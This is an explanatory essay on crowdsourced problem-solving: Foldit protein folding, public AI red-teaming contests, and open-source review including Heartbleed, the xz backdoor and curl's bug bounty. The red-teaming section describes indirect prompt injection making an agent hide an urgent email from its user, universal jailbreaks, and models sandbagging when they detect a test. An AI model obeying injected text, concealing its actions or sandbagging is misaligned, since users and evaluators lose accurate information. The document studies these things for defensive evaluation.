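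Foldit's puzzle page, *390: Unsolved monkey virus protein* (2010), lists the Contenders third among the groups, with 10,412 points to the leaders' 10,550. The researchers had used the score to narrow a million models to a list short enough to test, but they needed the X-ray data to find the right one.

Khatib and colleagues also report Foldit's weaker results in CASP9, a contest in which research groups predict protein structures that laboratories have nearly finished measuring. When the structure of a related protein was known, players did worse than the best automated methods. In other categories, many puzzles began with models that Rosetta had already optimised. Almost any large change lowered the score, so players made tiny improvements to shapes that were often wrong.

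The team tried counting scores only for shapes that differed enough from the starting model, but this didn't help much. For the last protein, they deliberately spoiled the doubtful parts of the model, which gave players room to improve it. A group called the Void Crushers then produced the contest's best prediction for that protein.

### Recipes

Players often repeated the same sequence of moves, so in 2009 the team let them save sequences as small programs called recipes. Players could make their recipes public for anyone to copy and modify. *Algorithm discovery by protein folding game players* (Khatib, Cooper and colleagues, 2011) covers three and a half months of recipe use in 2010. During that period, 721 players ran 5,488 different recipes a total of 158,682 times, and 568 players wrote recipes.

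The most popular recipe was Blue Fuse, which a player called vertex had adapted from someone else's. It reduces the penalty for overlapping atoms so the protein can squeeze together, then restores the penalty so the protein springs apart. It repeats this several times and keeps the best shape it finds. Players ran it 24,273 times, more than three times as often as any other recipe.

Baker's laboratory had meanwhile developed Fast Relax, a method very similar to Blue Fuse, but had not published it. Khatib and colleagues compared the two on 6,758 models of 62 proteins. Blue Fuse reached low energies faster than the laboratory's older published method, but not as fast as Fast Relax. However, Fast Relax could use Rosetta's full tools, while players had only the game's simplified ones. When the researchers rewrote Fast Relax with the game's tools, Blue Fuse did better in runs shorter than 200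 seconds, and players typically ran it for about two minutes.

Players could also use the score to check whether a stranger's recipe improved their shape. Most heard about good recipes by word of mouth. The researchers found no recipe that produced a top model without human help. Players had to decide which recipe to run, when to run it and on which part of the protein.

### From prediction to design

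Foldit later asked players to design proteins as well as predict their shapes. Players first redesigned part of an enzyme, in work that Christopher Eiben and colleagues published in 2012, and then began designing whole new proteins. The review *Recent advances in de novo protein design* reports that players started from a straight chain and produced more than ten million models. Researchers made 146 of the top designs in the laboratory, and 56 folded properly. The researchers worked out the structures of four, and all four closely matched the players' models.

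The 38% success rate is good evidence that the score was useful, because these proteins had to fold in a test tube as well as on a screen. Checking a model took almost no effort on a computer but more in the laboratory, which tested only about one model in 70,000.

Choosing which players' solutions to test takes more human work when the game's score is less reliable. In *Drugit*, a version of Foldit for designing small drug-like molecules, players suggested several thousand molecules over ten rounds. The researchers evaluated them by computer and asked a panel of experts to review them before choosing some to make. One of the molecules they made bound to the target protein as the player had intended.

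### When a higher score meant a worse protein

Rosetta's energy estimate is a proxy for how realistic a protein's shape is, so players can raise the score by finding a more realistic shape or one that the formula scores too highly.

The design paper by Cooper and colleagues describes two cases in which the team had to change the rules. In one, they had kept the game fast by letting parts of the protein distort slightly in ways that real proteins seldom do, and deducted points for each distortion. Players' solutions contained far too many distortions. If a distortion loses a player 10 points but allows a change worth 15, the player gains 5 points and anyone who avoids it falls behind. If the penalty rises to 20, the same move loses 5 points. The team raised the penalties until the distortions fell to a level that the biochemists could accept.

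The other case appeared in practice puzzles based on proteins whose structures the team already knew. Players often ended up further from the true structure than they had started. The biochemists added penalties for shapes that looked implausible in light of related proteins, and players then began to improve on the starting models. However, the new rules also restricted what players could try.

Players may not have been cheating in either case. They could not see the true structure, so they could not tell an error in the score from progress. This is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to maximise it. Training an AI assistant on users' ratings can produce flattery for the same reason.

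More players make the problem worse. Suppose one shape in 100,000 is badly wrong but gets an excellent score. A researcher who tries 100 shapes will probably never find one, but players who produce a million will find about ten, all near the top of the ranking. The team found the flaw in the practice puzzles because it knew the right answers, but on an unsolved protein the same scores would have looked like success.

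### How many players mattered

By 2010 more than 57,000 people had taken part. The three players who made the decisive improvements to the protease model would be about one in 19,000 of them, and the 568 people who wrote recipes during the study about 1%. These comparisons are rough because the total includes people who tried the game once and predates the protease puzzle. The number who worked seriously on that puzzle would be a fairer basis, but it isn't in the published accounts.

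The share is also misleading because Mimi's model built on grabhorn's, which built on spvincent's, and all three used tools that the team had improved by watching other players. The organisers could not have recruited the best players directly, since few of them worked in biochemistry. Akst's *Public Solves Protein Structure* describes the Contenders as a small group living on at least three continents. The open game was a way to find such people, and the other players may have contributed mainly by taking part and being compared with them.

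### What a problem needs

Few research problems could become a game like this, because the game needs an automatic score that updates within seconds and rewards partial progress. A proof assistant can reliably check a finished proof, but it doesn't score a promising idea that doesn't work yet. Competitions to make AI models misbehave can also score attempts automatically, though often only as successes or failures.

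The tools must also let players reach a solution. The Foldit team tested this by showing players the true structure of some proteins as a guide and checking that they could get close to it. People also have to be better than existing programs at some part of the search. Foldit players could recognise when a shape had to get worse before it improved. AI systems such as AlphaFold have since removed much of that advantage in predicting structures.

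Finally, the organisers need a separate test that players aren't optimising for, such as a comparison with X-ray data or a laboratory experiment. This test can be slow and expensive, because it only has to be run on the best entries. Without it, the organisers can't tell whether the players are solving the problem or have only learned to raise the score.

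## What do public red-teaming competitions find?

In public red-teaming competitions, contestants attack an AI model and earn points or money when it breaks a rule. As in Foldit, the organisers can keep the few entries that succeed and ignore the rest.

A security company called Gray Swan runs many of these competitions on a website called the Arena. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition that tested agents, AI models that can take actions such as sending email or editing files. Contestants used indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads. In one scenario, an agent checks a user's inbox for urgent messages, and the contestant writes the text of a marketing email in that inbox. The attack succeeds if the agent marks an important message about a deadline as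 read and gives the user no hint that anything went wrong.

The competition worked as follows:

1. A contestant picked a scenario and one of 13 models. The models had false names, which differed from one contestant to the next, so nobody could deliberately single out one company.
2. The contestant wrote an attack, saw the agent's response at once and could revise the attack as often as they liked.
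3. When they thought an attack had worked, they submitted it for judging.
4. Most scenarios had two judges. A program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and a language model scored how well the agent's final reply concealed it.
5. Contestants competed for $40,000 in prizes.
6. Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on models with public weights. The British and US government institutes received the full data. Gray Swan published only 95 of the successful attacks, all against a model with public weights, and none of these had worked on a closed model.

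### The first contests

The Inverse Scaling Prize paid for one kind of failure, tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) explains that contestants submitted a set of questions and answers, an argument for why the failure mattered, and graphs of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed. They could improve a first-round entry after reading reviewers' comments. The organisers offered up to $250,000 in total, including a $100,000 grand prize.

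Other researchers then tried eleven of the prize tasks on larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on six of them began to improve again once the models were large enough. The contestants had found real failures, but many did not keep getting worse as models grew, although the original graphs might have suggested they would.

Two contests in 2023 used much simpler definitions of failure. HackAPrompt set ten challenges in which contestants had to make a model print a specific phrase or reveal a hidden key. About 2,800 people from more than 50 countries wrote 600,000 prompts, which the organisers published with detailed documentation (*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, 2023). In the online game Tensor Trust, each player guarded an imaginary bank account with an access code and written instructions to a language model, and other players tried to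 persuade the model to let them in. *Tensor Trust* (2023) says the game's designers chose this task because a program could score it by comparing two pieces of text. The designers released the attacks and the game's code, and researchers were still using the data in 2026.

These judges are cheap to run and their verdicts are almost impossible to dispute, but a model does no harm by printing a silly phrase. The organisers of the 2023 event at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, asked for more serious failures, such as false information and demographic stereotypes. Foreign Policy's *Inside the White House-Backed Effort to Hack AI* (2023) reports that eight companies supplied models. Contestants worked for 50 minutes at a time on 156 computers, for a total of 2,200 sessions. Each success was worth between 20 and 50 points depending on difficulty, and the winner scored 510. The companies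 and organisers planned to publish their findings the following February.

### The competitions of 2025

The four main competitions of 2025 differed a great deal in size and in what counted as a success.

| Competition | Participants | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public test of its classifiers, February | 339 | more than 300,000 | 4 people passed all eight levels |
| Agent Red Teaming Challenge, March to April | almost 2,000 | about 1.8 million | about 62,000 |
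| OpenAI's challenge on Kaggle, August | more than 5,900 people, of whom over 600 teams were ranked | no count, because contestants could run the model themselves | 10 top entries, plus honourable mentions |
| Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection contest | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 |

Anthropic's classifiers are separate programs that read what a user asks and what the model writes, and block dangerous material. Before the public test, Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets detailed answers to all ten of its forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000 hours of work, 183 people found none. The public test lasted about a week and had eight questions. Nobody passed every level in the first five days, but four people then did, one of them with a technique that Anthropic accepted as universal.

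Anthropic has since changed the system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four versions by how many serious flaws red-teamers found per thousand queries. The older version checked questions and answers separately, while its successors examine the whole exchange, and the newest had the lowest rate of serious flaws. This is the clearest case of a developer redesigning a safeguard and using outside testers to measure the result. The public test may have been only one reason for the redesign, since Anthropic also had a bounty programme and its own research.

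The Agent Red Teaming Challenge was much larger. Gray Swan ran it with UK AISI, the main sponsor and a judge. Contestants attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios, such as persuading a medical clerk's assistant to disclose another patient's records. Gray Swan (2025) reports that contestants made every model fail many times in every scenario, though just 1.5% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model and 6.5% against the least resistant. The organisers also ran 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that most of these models failed in nearly all scenarios within ten tries per scenario.

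The sponsoring companies received the full set of attacks to test later models. Gray Swan's results do not list any changes the companies made. OpenAI tested an automated attacker on data from the later prompt injection contest. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says the US institute will also use the data to improve its own security measurements.

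OpenAI's challenge was more open-ended. The company offered $500,000 for previously unreported vulnerabilities in gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights it had released. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) gives the number of participants, and Holistic AI, one of the winners, says a panel chose the top ten entries. Contestants had to submit a written report and reproducible experiments. It is not publicly clear what OpenAI changed as a result, and it could not have recalled copies of the model already downloaded.

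Gray Swan's own prize funds have grown since 2025. The company's *Latest News* lists a challenge with a $300,000 fund, announced in October 2026, and describes the challenge as a search for new red-teamers.

### A few people do most of the damage

In the prompt injection contest, the 50 most active participants, about 11% of the total, accounted for roughly 88% of the attempts and a similar share of the successes. Successes were also concentrated in the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, where ten of the almost 2,000 participants made 8,955 unique breaks, about 14% of all successes. The top five tied at 924 breaks each and were ranked by speed. The tie suggests that they had run out of targets.

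Most contestants earned nothing. Gray Swan paid 161 people in the agent challenge, or about 8% of participants, and the highest payment in the top ten was $9,262. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* describes a 23-year-old security engineer who earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 Arena challenges in almost a year, or less than $10 each. He started for fun and is a volunteer by the definition used here, though not an amateur.

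Organisers have reasons to recruit widely even if a small group does most of the work. As with Foldit, they cannot easily tell in advance who will be good at red-teaming. The agent challenge offered $100 to each of the first 50 newcomers who scored a success. It also offered the top ten fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI, so it served partly as a recruitment test.

### Do crowds find what professional teams miss?

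Gray Swan's advertisement *Test Safety at Scale* promises to discover "the vulnerabilities your internal team can't." Gray Swan's published contests show that outsiders can break models that developers have already released. But a developer may have known about a weakness and released the model anyway because it had no good fix or thought the risk was small. Identifying the failures that the in-house team missed would require a list of the ones it had already found.

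Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, noted that OpenAI's Kaggle contest asked for new vulnerabilities without publishing a list of those OpenAI already knew about. Weedon also questioned who would decide what counted as evidence and what would happen to the findings.

A fair test would give the in-house team and the crowd the same model, the same rules and a similar amount of time, then compare their findings. Suppose the team finds 40 distinct flaws and the crowd finds 50, with 30 on both lists. The crowd has found 20 flaws that the team missed, and the team has found 10 that the crowd missed. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of the total number of flaws. If the two groups worked independently and every flaw was equally easy to find, the total would be about 40 × 50 / 30, or 67, so the two groups together would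 have missed about seven. Since some flaws are harder to find, the real total would probably be higher.

None of the 2025 contests published such a comparison. Anthropic's two tests come closest to showing the value of a larger crowd, because 339 people found a universal jailbreak after 183 had failed. However, both groups were outsiders, and the system and the questions changed between the tests.

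There is better evidence about automated attackers, which are programs that generate and try attacks without a person writing each one. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analysed Crucible, a platform where users try to solve security challenges. When users automated at least some of their work on a challenge, they solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% when they worked only by hand. Only 3–5% of users automated anything. Those users were probably more skilled to begin with and may have chosen challenges that suited automation, so the difference does not measure how much automation would help everyone else.

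*GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attack program that OpenAI trained through repeated play against other models. The researchers took scenarios from the prompt injection contest, removed the human contestants' attacks and had the program write new ones. The paper reports better results than the human entries achieved, but warns that this does not make the program universally better than human red-teamers. The comparison used stored attacks, so it does not show what the best contestants could have done against the same target with more time.

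People can also guide automated searches for jailbreaks. In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI tested four leading models with 1,000 random combinations of publicly documented techniques and 500 combinations that experts had helped to choose. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that the random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, while the expert-guided search found 385 with half as many combinations. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 18 and 231. Neither search found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Expertise made a large difference on the two more vulnerable models, but the experts were professionals, and the test did not measure what a crowd would have added.

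Automated attackers may also depend partly on crowds. Forbes BiH reports that Gray Swan uses attacks from the Arena to train Shade, its own automated attacker, so new attacks found by contestants may help Shade find the same ones later.

### Sixty-three successes from one idea

The number of successful attacks is a poor measure of how much a contest has found. Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates by computing a fingerprint of each attack and discarding any that matched another attack on the same model in the same scenario. This removes exact copies, but two attacks that differ by one comma have different fingerprints, so both count.

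They then looked for attacks with nearly the same wording. The largest group contained 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models, all from one contestant. The published totals include these as 63 failures, but a developer might reasonably treat them as one weakness, though an important one because it affected so many models. Three of the next four groups also came from one person each.

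Sharing attacks adds to the duplication. Tensor Trust showed players the full text of every attack on their account. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) reports that the designers meant this to help players repair their defences and expected them to reuse successful attacks on others. Copying helps players learn, but it also means that counting successful attacks overstates how many different weaknesses they found.

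Successes in the prompt injection contest rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of slowing down. This could mean that plenty of weaknesses were left to find, or that contestants kept applying the same successful method to new targets. To tell the difference, the organisers would have to plot the number of distinct methods against attempts.

Successful attacks on the strongest models seem to be more valuable. Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks that had succeeded against one model also worked on others. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of those sampled from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A contest that paid the same for every success would pay as much for attacks on Qwen, even though they may exploit weaknesses that developers of stronger models have already fixed.

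### Judges that make mistakes

A program can reliably check whether an agent deleted a file, but it can't easily check whether the agent's reply misled the user. Organisers use language models or people to judge that, and both can make mistakes. In the prompt injection contest, a language model scored each reply from 0 to 10 against written criteria, with a pass mark of 7. Dziemian and colleagues based the pass mark on experience from earlier contests and had not tuned it on this one. They did not show the judge the contestant's text, which makes it harder to win by manipulating the judge instead of the model under attack.

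In the agent challenge, contestants could appeal the judge's decisions to human experts at UK AISI. Appeals correct only wrongful rejections, because contestants have no reason to report that the judge wrongly accepted their attack. The organisers partly addressed this by running a stricter automatic judge before choosing attacks for their permanent test, but the figure of 62,000 successes comes from the original judging.

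Contests with human judges can have several people assess each entry, as Galaxy Zoo did with each galaxy. In the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, run by the mobile phone industry's trade association, GSMA, three randomly chosen judges review each entry and two must approve it. This is practical for short sessions with a few dozen contestants, but the 67,634 entries that people submitted in the prompt injection contest would require more than 200,000 judgements.

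Chance is another source of error, because a model can respond differently to the same text each time and Dziemian and colleagues tested each attack only once. Some successful attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model. If a contestant writes 50 slightly different attacks, each with a 2% chance of working, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A successful attack would still fail 98% of the time when repeated. Dziemian and colleagues would prefer to test each attack several times.

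The Kaggle contest shows how much harder judging becomes when the question is open. One participant, who writes as ndurner, received an honourable mention and later found a mistake in his entry. He had compared one experiment's result with the wrong baseline, so the entry reported the effect in the wrong direction. He published a correction with his code and data. The judges had missed the mistake, though it did not necessarily affect the work they praised.

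### What the prizes reward

When a contest ranks people by number of successes, the quickest way to win is to collect easy ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest that paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, which encourages brevity whether or not the failure is serious.

Organisers have tried to correct for this. The DEF CON event in 2023 gave more points for harder tasks. In the agent challenge, Gray Swan had separate prizes for being first to make a particular model fail in a particular way, and for finding harmless requests that models wrongly refused, provided the refusals were meaningfully different from one another. A small Gray Swan contest at DEF CON in 2025 paid four prizes of $250 for the attacks that a panel found most interesting, with no reward for speed. This makes repetitive entries less profitable, but somebody has to read the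 attacks and decide which are interesting.

A strict definition of success can also hide useful results. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic's first test counted only universal jailbreaks, because he thought a technique that worked on some of the ten questions would still reveal worrying gaps. A universal jailbreak would be much more useful to somebody who needs detailed help with every stage of a dangerous project, but in other cases a single answer might be enough to cause harm. Anthropic's public test had eight levels, so it at least showed how far each contestant got.

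Free access to a model also attracts people with other aims. When Anthropic later measured flaws per thousand queries, it excluded users if the classifiers had blocked 5% or less of their queries, because they might have been using the bounty programme for something other than red-teaming. Counting their ordinary queries as failed attacks would have made the system look safer than it was.

Contest results are also an imperfect measure of real-world risk. In the prompt injection contest, contestants could see the agent's conversation with the user and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would often have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the success rates as an upper limit for attackers who get one attempt. They had also asked some companies to switch off the extra filters that normally protect their products, so the contest measured the models rather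 than the full products.

### Forbidden answers and dangerous dispositions

A successful attack shows that someone can make a model do something forbidden. Alignment researchers also want to know about a model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do when nobody is attacking it. For example, it might hide its mistakes from users or behave better when it detects a test. A single transcript is weak evidence of a disposition, especially if a contestant spent hours pushing the model towards that behaviour.

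If a model deceives its user in one out of every 1,000 ordinary tasks, somebody would have to examine about 3,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A crowd could do that many, but it would have to give the model ordinary work and inspect the results carefully. The 1.8 million attempts in the agent challenge do not help much in finding this kind of deception, because the contestants were trying to cause failures.

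Some contests have moved closer to this question. After the agent challenge, Gray Swan ran Dangerous Reasoning, which offered $20,000 and which it lists as complete. Contestants had to get a model to produce dangerous reasoning even when its final answer looked harmless. That reveals problems that checking only the answer would miss, but contestants were still trying to provoke them.

The honourable mention in OpenAI's contest was closer to an ordinary experiment than to a race for successful attacks. In *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, ndurner reports that the judges praised his work on "evaluation-aware sandbagging", in which a model performs worse when it seems to recognise that someone is testing it. Studying this requires comparing the model's behaviour under different conditions over many trials, and judges need much longer to check such work than to check a successful attack.

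Organisers can test whether crowds are good at red-teaming by planting flaws for them to find. The European Space Agency tried a version of this with models that forecast spacecraft measurements. The organisers planted triggers in the models (input patterns that distort the forecast), and contestants had to reconstruct them. Because the organisers knew the triggers, a program could score each entry by how closely it matched them. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) reports that 1,396 people joined and 230 submitted at least one solution. Most of the improvement in the best score came in the first month.

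A similar contest could use language models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive users in certain situations. Contestants would look for the hidden behaviour without knowing what it was, and the organisers could measure how often contestants found it and how often they reported something that wasn't there. Success would be only indirect evidence that contestants could find tendencies that arise by accident, since those might be subtler than anything the organisers thought to plant.

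## How does open-source software keep its quality when anyone can submit a change?

The maintainers of a software project have to decide on every submitted change, whereas the organisers of a red-teaming contest can ignore the attacks that fail. If maintainers accept a bad change, it may break the program for all its users. In Linux, each change passes through several people, each relying partly on the judgement of the one before.

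### How a change gets into Linux

Suppose a programmer's touchpad stops working whenever her laptop wakes from sleep, and she traces the fault to a driver, the part of Linux that controls the device. Her correction would normally take this route:

1. She edits the code, tests it on her laptop and writes a short explanation of the fault. She adds a line with her name to certify that she has the right to submit the code.
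2. A script tells her who maintains the driver. She emails the change, called a patch, to those people and to a public mailing list.
3. Anyone on the list can reply. A reviewer might point out that her patch breaks another model of touchpad, so she posts a second version, and perhaps a third.
4. The maintainer of that part of Linux, called a subsystem, accepts the patch into a separate copy of the code and adds a second name below hers.
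5. Another maintainer regularly combines the copies from all the subsystems into a test version. Automated systems build and run it on many kinds of computer and report any failures.
6. Every nine or ten weeks, Linus Torvalds opens a two-week "merge window", in which the subsystem maintainers ask him to take the changes they have collected.
7. For about seven more weeks he accepts little except corrections. He publishes a test version each week and then the finished release.

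Torvalds can't read every change to the Linux kernel himself. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for 6.19*, counted 14,344 changes in the version released on 8 February 2026, or about 205 a day over ten weeks. Torvalds relies on maintainers he has worked with for years, and they rely on others for smaller parts of the kernel. Each patch lists the people who vouched for it.

Linux 6.19 had 2,141 contributors, a record, and 333 of them were contributing for the first time. But few contributors are volunteers in the sense used here, because chip makers, phone makers and cloud companies employ programmers to make Linux work with their products. According to the Linux Foundation's 2017 report on kernel development, unpaid developers made 8.2% of the changes, down from 14.6% in 2012. Paid staff are even more dominant among maintainers. In Linux 6.15, an earlier version, maintainers with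 no employer handled 2.4% of the patches, and those whose employer was unknown handled another 2.8% (Corbet, 2025, *Development statistics for the 6.15 kernel*).

These figures are imprecise, since an Intel employee may also work on Linux at weekends. They also don't show which paid contributors began as volunteers, and programmers who regularly get changes into Linux tend to receive job offers. Even so, Linux today is much better evidence of how strangers with different employers can work on one program than of what unpaid people can achieve in their spare time.

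### The core and the wider circle in Apache

The Apache web server, a program that sends web pages to visitors' browsers, was closer to a volunteer project. *Two case studies of open source software development* (Mockus, Fielding and Herbsleb, 2002) covers Apache's first four years or so, when no large company ran it. Almost 400 people contributed code, but the 15 most active wrote 88% of the lines added.

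Other people did more of the repair work. The same 15 people made only 66% of the changes that fixed reported faults. A much larger group of 3,060 people sent in 3,975 fault reports, and most of them sent only one. Benkler's idea of granularity helps explain this pattern. Anyone who runs the program can report a crash, but adding a major feature requires knowing how the rest of the code works.

Only 591 of the reports, about 15%, led to a change in the code or documentation. The core developers therefore had many reports to read that resulted in no change, long before anyone could write one with a language model.

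Mockus and colleagues predicted that a project with a strong core of developers but no wider circle of contributors would keep adding features and eventually fail because too few people found and fixed its faults. They also found that Apache had more faults per line after release than commercial programs did, but fewer than those programs had before their final round of testing. Apache had no such round, so its users in effect did the testing.

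They then studied Mozilla, a larger project backed by Netscape. They concluded that a project that needs a core of more than about 15 people can't rely on informal coordination alone and needs formal rules about who owns which code and who must inspect it. Linux's subsystem maintainers are an arrangement of this kind.

### Heartbleed

In his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond gave the best-known explanation of why open code might be good: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that with enough testers and programmers, somebody will soon notice almost any problem and somebody will find the solution obvious.

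OpenSSL, an open-source library that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites, is a hard case for this claim. In 2011 a doctoral student named Robin Seggelmann contributed a feature called a heartbeat, in which one computer sends a short message and the other sends it back to show that the connection still works. The sender also states the message's length, which OpenSSL did not check. If an attacker sent the three letters "hat" and claimed to have sent 500, the server replied with "hat" and the next 497 characters in its memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. An attacker could get about 64,000 characters at a time and repeat the request as often as they liked.

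Stephen Henson, OpenSSL's main developer, reviewed the change and missed the mistake. The faulty version came out in March 2012. Two years later, a researcher at Google and a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon found the bug independently. By then about 17% of the web's encrypted servers were vulnerable.

Hundreds of millions of people depended on OpenSSL, but almost nobody read its code. Henson was the only person who worked on it full time, and donations came to about $2,000 a year. After the discovery, technology companies paid for more developers through a fund at the Linux Foundation.

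OpenSSL did have too few eyeballs, and one can defend Raymond on that ground. But if every missed bug is explained that way, no bug could ever count against his claim. Finding a bug also depends on who is looking and what they are able to notice. Apache's users could report crashes because they could see them. A server with the Heartbleed bug worked normally, so its users had nothing to report. Only somebody who read the code closely or tested it with deliberately false messages would find the fault, and that takes skill and time.

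### The xz backdoor

Unlike Seggelmann and Henson's mistake, the fault in xz, a file-compression program included in most Linux-based operating systems, was deliberate. Lasse Collin had maintained xz for years, mostly alone. In late 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful patches. The following year, several other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed him to appoint another maintainer. Nobody has linked these accounts to real people. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby. He gave Tan more responsibility, and by 2023 Tan could accept changes and publish releases.

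In February 2024 Tan added a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. The malicious code was inside files that looked like damaged archives. A compression program needs such files for testing, and nobody expects to be able to read them. The script that extracted the code was in the packaged release that makers of operating systems download, but not in the public repository, where a reviewer would normally look. On some systems the backdoor would have let anyone with the right secret key run commands over the internet.

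Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was testing a database when he noticed remote logins taking half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first infected release. The backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used operating systems, but few of the stable versions that most people run.

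The xz case supports Raymond's claim better, since Freund could investigate a stranger's program only because its code was open. But he was not reviewing xz when he noticed the problem. If the backdoor had run faster, he might not have looked, and it could have spread to a large share of the world's servers.

Tan gained Collin's trust the way open-source contributors normally do, by building a record of useful work. Apache's core group also voted in new members after they had contributed, usually for more than six months. Such a record is good evidence of competence but much weaker evidence of good intentions, because an attacker willing to do two years of useful work can build one too. In the Busy Beaver Challenge, a proof assistant checks proofs, so an anonymous contributor's intentions hardly matter. Ordinary software such as xz has no equivalent check, because nobody has formally specified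 everything it must never do.

OpenSSL, with one full-time developer, and xz, with one tired volunteer, both had far too few reviewers. People using AI tools have since made this shortage worse by sending maintainers much more to read.

### curl and its bug bounty

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, an open-source program for transferring data over the internet that runs on billions of devices. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) explains that the project paid rewards for finding security flaws from April 2019 until 31 January 2026. By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 real flaws, or about $1,100 each, so the rewards were probably good value for several years.

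The project spent time as well as money, because somebody had to check the reports that were wrong. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025. In his July 2025 blog post *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg wrote that each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for between half an hour and three hours each. A single report therefore took 1.5 to 12 person-hours. When 15% of reports are real, the team spends 10 to 80 person-hours for each flaw it learns about, and at 5% this rises to between 30 and 240.

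LWN's *Stenberg* quotes him saying these reports take "a serious mental toll". He also suspected many reporters of bad faith, because they argued at length that a small fault was critical but rarely helped to fix it.

Stenberg estimated in the July post that about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop", meaning worthless text from a language model. Removing all of them would have raised the share of reports that identified real flaws only from 5% to about 6%. So either people were also writing worse reports themselves, or much of the AI-written material was harder to recognise than Stenberg thought.

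He tried several remedies before ending the bounty, according to LWN. He added a question about AI use to the submission form. Three or four people answered honestly, and then reporters stopped admitting to it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked better, though not well enough. The notice that ended the programme, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, says the rewards encouraged people to invent problems.

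Gray Swan could accept thousands of failed attacks because its judging was mostly automatic, but curl's team had to read every report. An open invitation with a cash prize is therefore much riskier when people have to check the submissions.

AI tools have also found real faults in curl. Joshua Rogers, who is known for finding bugs with AI, welcomed the end of the bounty, according to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. In May 2026 the article added his account of a scan by one of Anthropic's most capable models. Curl's team confirmed one of the five supposed vulnerabilities it found. Three others described behaviour that the documentation already explained, and the last was an ordinary bug. People still had to examine all five, although one in five is a far better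 rate than one in twenty.

### Rules for AI-written changes

Some projects have banned AI-written code. Gentoo, a Linux-based operating system, did so in 2024, and QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, followed in 2025. These bans rely on submitters' honesty, as Stenberg's form did. They may still be useful, because a maintainer can cite the rule to reject obviously AI-written code without arguing.

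The Linux kernel project allows AI assistance but holds the human submitter responsible for the patch and asks for a tag naming the tool. When LWN (2026) looked at the changes waiting for version 7.1, only 105 out of more than 12,000 had the tag. The true share of AI-assisted changes is probably higher, because nothing forces submitters to add it. LWN also noted a recent rise in new contributors but could only guess at the reasons. The workload keeps growing. By 28 June 2026, according to LWN's *The rest of the 7.2 merge window*, Torvalds had accepted 13,412 changes for version 7.2, the most in any merge window since early 2024.

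More patches require more reviewing. In Linux's networking subsystem, Jakub Kicinski publishes a score for each participant, which is roughly the number of patches they reviewed minus the number they posted. People who post more than they review get a negative score (Kicinski, 2026, *netdev development stats for 7.0 (and some AI review thoughts)*). The score gives credit for reviewing, which a count of accepted changes leaves out, and it shows which companies send in code without helping to check anyone else's.

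### Inspect Evals

Inspect Evals, the public collection of AI evaluations, has run into the same shortage of reviewers. It opened in May 2024 and at first took code from anyone. Volunteers in its five-week cohorts wrote a plan before they began, and a manager and another volunteer reviewed it. They then worked in pairs to check each other's programs. Automated tests confirmed that the code ran, and a reviewer read records of trial runs to check that a capable model or a person could complete the tasks. A broken tool in the test will make a model fail and look less capable than it is.

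Contributors also had to reproduce a published result. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) explains that the score had to come within 5% of the original and that larger differences needed investigation. Such differences were fairly common because the original researchers often hadn't published their exact settings.

Running a model costs money, so contributors often tested only a sample, up to a limit of $100 or 10–20% of the questions. This weakens the check. If a model's true score is 70% and a contributor tests it on 100 questions, a perfect program will still give a result more than five points off nearly a quarter of the time by chance. With 1,000 questions, this would almost never happen. A bug that shifts the score by three points could also easily pass a 100-question test.

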